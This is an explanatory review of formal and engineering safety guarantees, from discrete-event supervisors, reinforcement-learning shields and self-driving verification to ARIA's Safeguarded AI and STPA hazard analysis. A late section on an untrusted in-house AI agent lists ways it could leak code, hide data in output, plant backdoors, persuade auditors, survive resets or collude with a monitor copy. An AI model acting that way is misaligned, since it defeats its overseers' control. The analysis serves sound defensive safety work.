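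Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey a general theory of such restrictions. They model a system as a sequence of events, some controllable, which a *supervisor* can switch off, and some uncontrollable, such as a machine breakdown. A supervisor can enforce a set of permitted runs only if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted run into a forbidden one. The union of two sets that meet this condition also meets it, so merging all the acceptable sets gives the largest one. The supervisor that enforces this largest set restricts the system as little as possible.

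Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Some doors admit only the cat and others only the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door except one. It must keep the animals from sharing a room and make sure both can always return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave first and shuts the other in. The cat may roam the rest of the maze, while the mouse may visit only rooms it can get back from. A certified plan would fix one route for each animal.

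This result depends on requiring only safety, or only that the goal remain possible. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, prove that, under their definitions, only games about avoiding bad positions have a most permissive winning strategy. The loop between A and C shows why. Suppose the system must also reach G. A rule that permits *b* at A at most five times, and *a* thereafter, meets this requirement. So does a rule with a limit of six, or seven. Each higher limit allows more, but removing the limit allows the endless loop, so no rule is the most permissive.

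Ramadge and Wonham require only that the system can still complete its task, a property they call *nonblocking*. The loop satisfies this weaker requirement because the goal can always be reached from A and C. Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt (2020) show that basic supervisor design corresponds to a game with a cooperative element, and that this game does have a maximally permissive solution. A designer who wants to ensure that the system reaches the goal has to add a constraint, such as a limit on the number of detours.

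Permissiveness also has a safety benefit. Bernet and colleagues point out that a temporary fault can make some actions unavailable. A controller with only one permitted action has to wait if the fault affects that action, while a controller with several may be able to take another.

### Shields for learned policies

A shield applies the same idea to a system that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an algorithm computes the safe region from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, assuming the environment's worst-case behavior. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system inside that region. It can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward.

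One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

The guarantee does not depend on how the learner works or what its objective is. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could turn that action into a violation.

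A shield doesn't make the policy behind it safe, however. When the shield replaces an unsafe choice, the training may penalise the learner for that choice or credit it with the result of the replacement. The final policy may still contain unsafe choices even with a penalty, and without one such choices can easily be part of the best policy. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, and a certificate for the shielded system would not cover the policy alone.

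### What the shield must know and control

The risk in the seven-state system is zero only if the table is correct, the shield can tell which state the system is in, and the shield can block the actions on its list.

The model used to compute a shield's table can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues build their game so that the system wins automatically if the environment departs from the model. Their algorithm needs this convention because no strategy can prepare for unlimited behaviour, but the guarantee ends with the first event outside the model. Omissions from the model matter most when the system is pursuing some other goal. If B had a third action that led to D and the analyst had left it out, random slips would seldom trigger it, but a system heading for X would use it every time.

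A shield with poor observation usually becomes more restrictive before it becomes useless. If it cannot distinguish any of the seven states, it can still permit only *a* everywhere, which leaves exactly the certified plan. But suppose the results of *a* and *b* at B were swapped, so that *a* led to D and *b* to G. Since *a* would still be the only safe action at C, a shield that could not distinguish B from C would have no action that was safe in both. It would have to keep the system out of at least one of them.

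Actions that the shield cannot block, which Ramadge and Wonham call uncontrollable, have a similar effect. The shield has to intervene earlier. If nothing can prevent *b* at B or at C, the shield must keep the system out of both states by blocking *b* at S and at A. The certified plan is then the only permitted run. If nothing can prevent *b* at A either, no shield can guarantee safety from S.

A shield placed after the agent can correct a wrong instruction, but not a right instruction that the machinery carries out wrongly. If the 1 per cent slips happen after the shield, either action can produce either result. No action at B is then certain to avoid D, and no action at C is certain to avoid X. As a result, A and S have no certainly safe action either, so the shield can't approve any action. The best the designers can do is use the recovery rule and accept a risk of 0.02 per cent.

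### A partial map with a trusted backup

Part of the objection has a good answer, because a shield doesn't need to classify every state. It needs only a set of states from which the system has a proven way to stay safe. Suppose an analyst has certified the action *a* from S, A and B but has never examined C or D. A monitor can approve any action that leads to S, A, B or G and block the rest. It blocks *b* at both B and A, although *b* would have been safe at A. The system loses that option, but the analyst doesn't have to examine C or D.

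Engineers often build this as a *Simplex* arrangement, in which a simple, proven controller takes over from a complex, unverified one. *A Safety Monitoring Concept for Fully Automated Driving* (Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson, 2020) applies the principle to a heavy vehicle. At each decision point, a monitor checks whether a safe manoeuvre will still exist at the next one. If so, it approves the main driving system's command. Otherwise, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre verified one step earlier. Safety follows by induction, since the vehicle always has a verified manoeuvre in reserve.

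The check has to be fast, so Kojchev and colleagues fix the rule for the safe manoeuvre and work backward to compute in advance the states from which it succeeds. In a simulated highway drive at 70 km/h without other traffic, the monitor kept the vehicle out of hazardous states even though the vehicle's motion planner was unsafe. The researchers can treat errors in the model and the measured state as part of the disturbance, but they caution that confirming such a model is not trivial.

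A safety controller that works from only a few states would take over constantly, so Schürmann, Klischat and colleagues, in *Formal Safety Net Control Using Backward Reachability Analysis*, design the controller together with the region of states from which it works. They fix the states where the system must end up and work backward to find the largest region from which the safety controller can bring it there despite any disturbance within a given bound. While the system runs, a forward calculation predicts where the unverified controller could take it in the next interval. If every predicted state lies inside the region and meets the other constraints, the unverified controller keeps running. Otherwise, or if the calculation doesn't finish in time, the safety controller takes over.

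This arrangement reduces the amount of mapping, but the map must still be accurate for the states it covers. The monitor must also detect when the system is about to leave the region, and the backup must be able to take control. Engineers can often meet these conditions for an unreliable controller on well-understood machinery. The conditions are much harder to meet for a system that may look for actions the model omits or find ways to interfere with the monitor.

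### Deciding one state at a time

An analyst can also check individual states as needed. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) take a learned policy that reaches a failure during testing and determine, for each state on the way, whether any safe policy exists from there. The step to correct is a *fault*, an action that can take the system from a safe state to one where no policy can guarantee safety. In the seven-state run through S, B, D and X, the fault is *b* at B, not the earlier deviation at S.

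A full backward analysis seems ideal for this task except for its memory use. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions, but Schmalz and Jain found that it ran out of memory on their test problems, which had up to 80 integer variables, before it could finish listing the failure states. A compact representation solved that problem but grew too large after a few backward steps.

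An existing algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forward from the state in question and stops as soon as it finds a safe policy. It usually works well, but Schmalz and Jain constructed problems on which it has to follow every path separately. With 30 layers, such a problem has only 62 states but more than a billion paths.

The new algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and tries to prove it safe. When it finds an unsafe state, it records it, changes the policy as little as possible and tries again. Its running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions times the number of states. It decided almost all the test cases within a second. On most of them it performed about as well as TarjanSafe, but it was exponentially faster at recognising safe states in a version of *Flappy Bird*, where a bird must keep flying past obstacles indefinitely.

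The search is fast because safe policies in these problems often consist of a short cycle that the system can repeat forever, and proving that no safe policy exists rarely requires searching deeply. Trying actions in the learned policy's order of preference gave no advantage over trying them in the order the model happened to list them.

iPI thus answers the question behind the backward map (does any safe way forward exist?) by looking for a single certificate. When it succeeds, it has also found a policy that could serve as the backup. The answer covers only the state in question, and the method assumes a known model and full observation. If the system later deviates into a state that nobody has checked, the analyst has to run the algorithm again, and the answer will help only if it arrives before the system's next irreversible step.

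## Proof on the road and proposals for advanced AI

A self-driving car has to meet that deadline many times a second, and researchers have tried both strategies on it. Some have tried to map every state from which a crash is unavoidable. Others have the car check one manoeuvre at a time as it drives, and make sure it always has an escape manoeuvre already proven safe.

### States from which a crash is unavoidable

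*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an *inevitable collision state* as one from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever path it follows. It is a doomed state where the harm is a collision. The robot need not be close to an obstacle yet, because the definition accounts for how the robot and the obstacles move.

LaValle's textbook passage, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. A vehicle with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and it can stop within 2 metres only if it is travelling at about 20 km/h or less. Doubling the speed makes the region of inevitable collision in front of the wall four times as deep. At very low speeds, the region is hardly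 larger than the wall.

That formula identifies every dangerous state for one vehicle with one wall and one direction of travel. On an open road the vehicle can also swerve, and Bekris explains in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States* that an exact answer would then require checking infinitely many plans, each infinitely long. The usual shortcut is to check a few escape manoeuvres, such as braking as hard as possible or matching the speed of a moving obstacle. If one works, the state is certainly safe, but if none does, it may still be safe because another manoeuvre might work.

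Several obstacles together can doom a vehicle that could escape each of them alone. Suppose a van blocks the lane ahead and a lorry is overtaking on the left. Without the lorry, the car could swerve left, and without the van it could stay in its lane. With both, it may have no way out. An analyst who mapped the doomed states for each obstacle and merged the two maps would miss this state. The correct procedure takes one manoeuvre at a time, collects the states from which it would hit any obstacle, and then keeps only the states that every manoeuvre has in common:

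ICS(O, Γ) = ⋂ over γ in Γ of ( ⋃ over i of ICS(Oᵢ, γ) )

Here Γ is the chosen set of manoeuvres and the Oᵢ are the obstacles.

Even this procedure requires accurate predictions of where every obstacle will go. Fraichard points out in a later article that nobody has such predictions on a real road. A cautious planner can treat every position that another vehicle could reach as occupied, but these positions spread over time until they cover the road and leave no safe plan. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues describe the same problem in crowds, where a robot that avoids every state that might be an inevitable collision state has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and accept a certain level of risk. The algorithm in *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* approximates the map more carefully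 and guarantees safety over unlimited time in two special cases, but not in general.

Probabilistic methods can reduce the risk of a collision but cannot rule one out, so Fraichard prefers a weaker guarantee that engineers can prove. Under *passive safety*, the vehicle will be at rest if a collision happens. The vehicle can achieve this without any information about what others will do. Another vehicle could still hit the stationary car, but if every moving object obeyed the same rule, there would be no collisions.

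### Too many situations to check in advance

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimate how many traffic situations a developer would have to cover before a car went on the road. They count the variables needed to describe one scene:

| Part of the scene | Variables for each | Number | Variables in total |
|---|---|---|---|
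| Other road users | 4 (two for position, speed, orientation) | 10 | 40 |
| Lanes | 3 (width, curvature, rate of change of curvature) | 5 | 15 |
| The car itself | 8 (including friction and mass) | 1 | 8 |

If each variable can take 20 values, the number of situations is (20⁴)¹⁰ × (20³)⁵ × 20⁸ = 20⁶³, or about 10⁸².

The figure is rough. With 10 values per variable, it would be 10⁶³. It also includes impossible scenes, such as two cars in the same place, and leaves out the difference between a cyclist and a lorry. But no plausible correction makes the number small enough for anyone to check the situations one by one.

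Test driving has a similar problem. Pek and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 440 million kilometres to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they perform better than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years and have to start again after every major software change.

A car on the road is in only one of these situations at a time, and it needs an answer only for that one.

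### How a fail-safe trajectory works

The method that Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe adds a safety layer between the car's motion planner and its controller. The planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most probably do. The safety layer then goes through these steps:

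1. Compute every position that each of the other road users could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
2. Follow the proposed path to the last moment at which a safe escape is still certain to exist.
3. From that moment, plan a *fail-safe trajectory*, an escape that avoids all the positions from step 1 and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.
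4. If this succeeds, let the car follow the proposed path up to that moment, with the new escape attached. If it fails, keep to the path and escape from the previous round.

Pek and Althoff's proof uses the same kind of induction that Kojchev and colleagues use for their heavy vehicle. It starts from a car at rest, and an old escape remains valid in the next round because it already allowed for everything other road users could lawfully do. Unlike Kojchev and colleagues, Pek and Althoff plan a new escape for each situation.

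In the design by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, the car also keeps its latest escape path in a separate, redundant memory. If the computer fails to produce a new path, the car can still follow the stored one.

The predicted positions don't cover the whole road because the software looks only a few seconds ahead and assumes that drivers follow traffic law. *The accident preventers* (2020), an article from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where the researchers developed the method, gives the horizon as three to six seconds. The legal assumptions include that nobody reverses along a lane or moves into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver and predicts a wider range of movements.

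A short horizon would be dangerous if the escape could end one second before an unavoidable crash. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff therefore compute which final states stay safe indefinitely. They begin with a car stopped behind another stopped vehicle, then work backward, adding each state from which the car can reach a state already known to be safe without a collision. This method finds safe states directly, so the analyst never has to list the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

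Computing the full set would take too long on the road, so the software uses simple formulas that find only part of it. One gives the necessary gap to the vehicle in front:

gap = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·δ

The car has speed *v*, maximum braking *a* and reaction time δ. The vehicle in front has speed *w* and maximum braking *b*, assumed to be at least *a*. The gap is the car's own stopping distance minus that of the vehicle in front, plus the distance the car covers before it reacts. The researchers' vehicle trials used maximum braking of 4 m/s² for the car and 5 m/s² for other vehicles, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With both vehicles at 50 km/h, these values give a gap of 9 metres.

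A second formula covers escapes by changing lanes. Together, the two formulas leave out some safe states, because the last possible escape usually combines braking with steering. Leaving them out lets the car compute an answer quickly.

### Trials with a BMW

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series car at speeds of up to 54 km/h. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already described tests of an earlier form of online checking with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

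In one experiment they gave the car a deliberately bad planner, which chose random target speeds and weaved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 36 km/h towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it. The safety layer allowed this for seven seconds, then braked, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian and then stopped. The checks in these three experiments took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

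The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments. That alone is weak evidence of a low crash rate, since a system that crashed in an average of one in 50 such experiments would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing all 127 without a crash. The trials are better evidence that a real car can follow the escapes the planner computes, even though the planner uses a simplified model of how a car moves.

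The experiments involved simple scenes, so Pek and Althoff also studied dense traffic near Munich. A person drove a BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route on the afternoon of 13 March 2019, and the researchers ran the checks on the recordings afterwards. They report the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed (1.64 per cent), and the researchers examined each failure by hand:

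| Reason for the failed check | Number | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Unjustified |
| Software failed to find an existing escape | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

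By this count, 47 interventions were justified and 54 were not. Pek and Althoff class the 18 uncertain cases as justified because a safety check has to allow for uncertainty, though a passenger might well call some of those cases false alarms. The failures came in clusters because the software ran a check roughly every quarter of a second. All seven map failures, for example, came from a single traffic situation. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent.

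If the prediction assumed that oncoming drivers give way when they should, most of the false alarms about right of way could disappear, but the car would be exposed to any driver who didn't. Every such assumption reduces false alarms but adds a way for the guarantee to fail.

The Munich drives measure how often the layer would step in, but not how many crashes it would prevent, because it never controlled the car. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) gave the layer control of a simulated car in scenarios built from recorded Munich traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users.

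### What the guarantee leaves out

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call their guarantee *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. An accident can still happen if somebody else breaks the rules. The software predicts a wider range of behavior after a driver's first violation, but by then the car may be unable to avoid a collision.

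Pek and Althoff see an advantage in being able to prove, after a collision, that another road user broke the rules. Such a proof would matter to a manufacturer facing a lawsuit. A regulator estimating how many people will be hurt also needs to know how often other drivers break the rules, which the proof does not show.

The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. To allow for what lies beyond, the software places imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the field, so that the car can always stop within the distance it can see. This does not help when an object is in view but the system fails to recognise it. Fraichard recalls a crash in May 2016 that killed the driver of a self-driving vehicle after its camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A safety layer using that camera's input could have produced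 a valid proof that the car was safe, because the proof would have assumed an empty road.

Pek and Althoff assume that redundant equipment handles hardware faults, and they do not examine whether the software is correct. The prototype they built with Koschi has only a few thousand lines of code, so manufacturers could check it with ordinary software verification tools, which they could not do with a large learned planner.

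Newer work replaces some of the worst-case assumptions with statistics. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses learned models to predict where other vehicles will go, then enlarges the predicted areas until they contain the real movements with high probability. On recorded driving data, the monitor rejected far fewer safe plans while still catching unsafe ones. Its guarantee can also cover unlawful driving, but only to the extent that such driving appears in the calibration data.

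Each check on the road certifies one manoeuvre lasting a few seconds. But the car executes only manoeuvres that have passed a check, so the layer as a whole limits the planner whatever its policy. The experiment with the random planner tests this claim directly, though the planner could not bypass the layer to control the brakes or alter the sensor readings.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

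Proposals for advanced AI try to extend this kind of guarantee well beyond driving. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including what is uncertain. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct.

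The self-driving car already has a simple world model, specification and verifier. The world model consists of the laws of motion and the lawful movements of other road users. The specification is that the car must not collide with anything, and the verifier is the check that runs several times a second.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, adopted this framework for its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a proof certificate in the programme shows that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Each certificate covers one policy, so developers need a new proof if they retrain the controller.

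*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, describes another of the programme's designs, in which the certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The BMW uses the same arrangement, which could limit any main controller if the monitor is suitable. A third possibility within the programme is to verify something that an AI produces, such as a computer program. The proof then covers the program whoever wrote it, so the properties proved do not depend on the AI's policy.

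Ammann also wants specifications to include probabilities, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome relative to the chance if the system did nothing. This suits fields like medicine and electricity supply, where inaction also carries risks.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The programme originally had a larger political aim. In its first statement, from early 2024, it proposed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, the programme director as of May 2026, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

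ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools, but it cancelled the competition for the money shortly before applications closed and moved the funds to the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills without this investment.

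ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a total budget of £59 million, according to its web page as of December 2026. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round will run to completion. It has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says it made these changes because AI has advanced faster than it projected and developers have made high-risk AI openly available, which it had hoped they might not do. The programme ends in late 2027.

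Software is a good place to start because it is already written in a formal language. Ammann cites an American military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle has been the effort of proving software correct, which has grown steeply with the software's size. ARIA is betting that AI will do most of that work. A small, trusted program can check the resulting proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. In a call for projects that closed in July 2026, ARIA asked some teams to build and verify components and others to attack them.

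Dalrymple's leading example in the interview is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The proof would cover a single program, but it would hold for any message an attacker might send. It would therefore certify one defending policy and limit every attacking policy. A verified container would limit an AI agent in the same way, whatever the agent was trying to do. The proof would cover only the channels included in its model. It would not cover an agent that persuaded an employee to open another connection, or one that did damage with actions it was allowed to take.

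### Filters that correct a language model

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac argue that no one can judge a language model's outputs in isolation, because the harm depends on how people respond over time. They propose treating a conversation as a game between the AI and its user, who may respond in any way within an agreed range. The state of the game includes the user's situation as well as the words exchanged. A *safety filter* allows an output if the AI could still prevent harm after the user's worst response, and otherwise replaces it.

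The calculation has the same form as the backward maps for pursuing aircraft, with the user in place of the disturbance. The agreed range of responses serves the same purpose as traffic rules for a car. If the range is too wide, the filter will block nearly everything, but if it is too narrow, a real user can respond in a way it doesn't cover.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Ravi Pandya, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2025) built filters of this kind for language-model agents and tested them in simulated driving and online commerce, where the disasters included collisions and bankruptcy. Nobody can write down the equations for such situations, so the filter uses the AI model's internal representation of the situation and learns by trial and error which states lead to disaster. It replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. Ordinary guardrails usually just refuse to act, which doesn't solve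 the problem when an agent is driving a car at speed. In the simulations, the filters steered agents away from disaster while preserving their performance on the task.

The researchers designed the filter to fit around any model, so it is meant to limit all policies. But it is a learned approximation without a proof, like the neural-network maps of aircraft collisions. If the model does not represent a hazard internally, the filter will miss it. The tests in simulated shopping and driving also provide little evidence of how the filter would handle an agent that looks for its mistakes.

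### The missing model of the world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only to the extent that the symbols describe it correctly. Dickson argues that no sufficiently accurate description exists, or is likely to exist soon, for the most serious harms from advanced AI, and that even a perfect one would need measurements of the present state of the world that nobody could collect. To prove that a new DNA sequence could not cause an epidemic, for instance, an analyst would need a validated model of its effects in the human body and of how people would pass it on.

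Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In their view, a world model need not be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The BMW's software supports this view, since it can prove useful things about the next five seconds without any information about why people drive or where they are going.

ARIA's researchers add that a model can be made deliberately cautious by including more possibilities than the world does. It can also represent ignorance directly instead of assigning exact probabilities. Ammann proposes checking new observations against the model while the system runs, so that people learn of a mismatch before relying on the proof any further. The programme also expects AI to make detailed models much easier to write.

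These replies work best for narrow tasks. A cautious model of traffic stays usable because physics limits how far a car can travel in five seconds, and traffic law excludes many of the movements that remain possible. The effects of an AI system that gives advice or writes software for millions of people have no comparable limits. A cautious model of those effects would soon have the problem Fraichard describes, in which everything is potentially dangerous and no action passes the check. Monitoring for a mismatch helps only if a safe response is still available. A car can usually stop, but an AI agent cannot take back information it has already sent to a stranger.

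Easier modelling doesn't remove the need for validation either. A computer can check that a proof follows from a model, but showing that the model is right takes evidence from the world. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme also has to give a regulator good reason to believe that a proof applies to the version of the system actually in use.

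The current projects will not settle the argument with Dickson. They may show that AI can prove large programs secure, but Dickson's objection was always weakest for software, and ARIA has dropped the round of projects that would have tested the method further on physical systems.

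## Expert hazard analysis: listing the routes to harm

For most dangerous systems, nobody has a model good enough to support a proof. Engineers instead ask people who know the system what could go wrong, using structured methods to get beyond the first few accidents that come to mind.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides expert hazard analysis methods into forward and backward ones. These methods rely on human judgement instead of a table of transitions.

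### Four methods and one water tank

Take a water tank like the one in the shielding example, which must neither overflow nor run dry. It has an inlet valve, a controller that opens and closes it, and two high-level cut-offs, either of which can stop the inflow if the water gets too high.

A *fault tree* starts from the harm. The analyst writes "tank overflows" at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives. The tank overflows if the inflow continues AND the first cut-off fails AND the second cut-off fails. The inflow continues if the valve sticks open OR the controller wrongly holds it open. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the harm. This tree has two, one in which the valve and both cut-offs fail and one in which the controller and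 both cut-offs fail.

An *event tree* starts from one initiating event, such as the valve sticking open, and runs forward. It branches on whether the first cut-off works, whether the second works if the first fails, and whether the floor drain can cope if both fail. Each path ends in an outcome, from no damage to a flooded basement. Analysts often use an event tree to lay out the sequence and a fault tree to estimate the chance that each safety system in it fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the two methods.

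In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers go through the parts one by one and list how each could fail, why, and with what effect. The valve could stick open, stick shut or leak. If it stuck shut, the tank would run dry, an outcome that a fault tree for overflow would not include. In an extended version, engineers also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection so that they can rank the failures. Because FMEA covers one part at a time, it is poor at finding harm that requires several failures at once.

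*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) can find routes to harm in which nothing breaks. The analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, what instructions they give and what feedback they receive. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could result if the controller fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Opening the valve at 95 litres would be an *unsafe control action*. The last step is to ask how that could happen. The controller might be working as designed but using a level reading that is ten seconds old and, at 2 litres a second, as much as 20 litres too low.

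### How a shared cause breaks the arithmetic

Suppose that in a given year the valve has a 1 per cent chance of sticking open, the controller has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly holding it open, and each cut-off has a 1 per cent chance of not working when needed. If all these failures are independent, the fault tree gives:

- Inflow continues: 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199
- Both cut-offs fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
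- Tank overflows: 0.0199 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000002, or 2 in a million

Now suppose the two cut-offs run the same software, and one in ten of each cut-off's failures comes from a bug that disables both. Each is still about as reliable as before. But the chance that both fail is now 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108, and the chance of an overflow rises to about 22 in a million.

| Assumption | Chance of overflow in a year | Compared with independence |
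|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 2 in a million | 1 |
| One in ten cut-off failures disables both | 22 in a million | 11 times |
| The same, with a third identical cut-off | 20 in a million | 10 times |
| Two cut-offs, and the shared bug also holds the valve open | 1,000 in a million | 500 times |

If the failures were independent, a third cut-off would make an overflow a hundred times less likely. With the shared bug, it reduces the risk by only about 7 per cent. In the last row a single fault is enough to cause the harm, so the redundancy gives almost no protection. The original diagram has no box for that fault, and an analyst who doesn't think of it will multiply the numbers and get 2 in a million.

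Nuclear engineers look for such faults deliberately. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) examines a reactor's information display and concludes that a single mistake in design or development could disable all the display's redundant channels if they share one design. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) combines STPA with fault trees for a digital system that shuts down a reactor. The analysis found 196 unsafe control actions, which produced 1,184,652 cut sets even with combinations of more than six failures left out, too many to review by hand. For the protection system, however, the list reduced to thirteen potential common-cause failures, which a team can investigate.

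### STPA inside an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI agent that works inside the company that built it. The agent runs research experiments, reads and writes confidential code, and can browse the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, arguing that the company's safeguards would stop the agent from leaking code even if it tried.

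Mylius started with a list of 18 hazards from a threat model rather than using STPA to discover them. The paper prints four of them: the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, opens an unauthorised channel, hides data in harmless-looking output, or plants a backdoor. Mylius then drew the control diagram, including the security team, the monitoring software and the human auditor, and traced four unsafe control actions back to possible causes.

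| Unsafe control action | One way it could come about |
|---|---|
| The security team delays shutting the agent down after an attempted leak | Managers want urgent research finished, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them |
| A reset leaves some of the agent's memory in place | The reset has a bug, and nothing checks that it worked |
| The human auditor approves harmful work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions |
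| The agent stores notes that survive a reset | Its file permissions are broader than its task requires |

Only the second involves a broken part. The others come from incentives, persuasion and permissions, and an analyst who looked only for component failures could easily miss them.

One of the system's monitors is a second copy of the agent, and Mylius allows that the two might collude. The chance that the agent misbehaves and the chance that this monitor misses it may therefore not be independent, so multiplying them would be a mistake, as it was for the cut-offs that shared a software bug.

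Mylius concludes that the analysis identified factors that would strengthen the safety case if addressed. This is weak evidence for comparing the methods, because Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, Mylius had it from the start, and Mylius does not count what each analysis found. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have reached similar results. A pilot at Google that Mylius cites is better evidence of practical value. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though people who had run the pilot made that judgement in hindsight.

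In Mylius's 2025 reading, the AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* places hazard identification early in the preparation of a safety case, so a hazard missed at that stage will probably be left out of the argument.

### Searching from both ends

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the likelihood and severity of the routes to harm that such methods find. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the technique for general-purpose AI, which has little failure history and may develop new kinds of failure on its own.

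The assessor starts from a list of the system's characteristics: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor supposes that one of these reaches its highest plausible level while the rest stay fixed, and asks what harm would become possible. The assessor also does this for pairs of characteristics, since two of them, such as reasoning ability and knowledge of computer security, may be more dangerous together than apart. The assessor also considers harms from things the system does well, which tests for errors tend to miss.

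Analysts then trace routes to harm both forward from capabilities and backward from harms. A forward chain might lead from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a security flaw, then to disrupted infrastructure and harm to the public. A backward chain might start from mass manipulation and lead back to a system that combines sophisticated reasoning with knowledge of human behaviour. Each direction can expose gaps in the other. If a backward chain ends at a capability from which no forward chain started, the forward list was incomplete. But comparing the two searches won't reveal a route that both missed.

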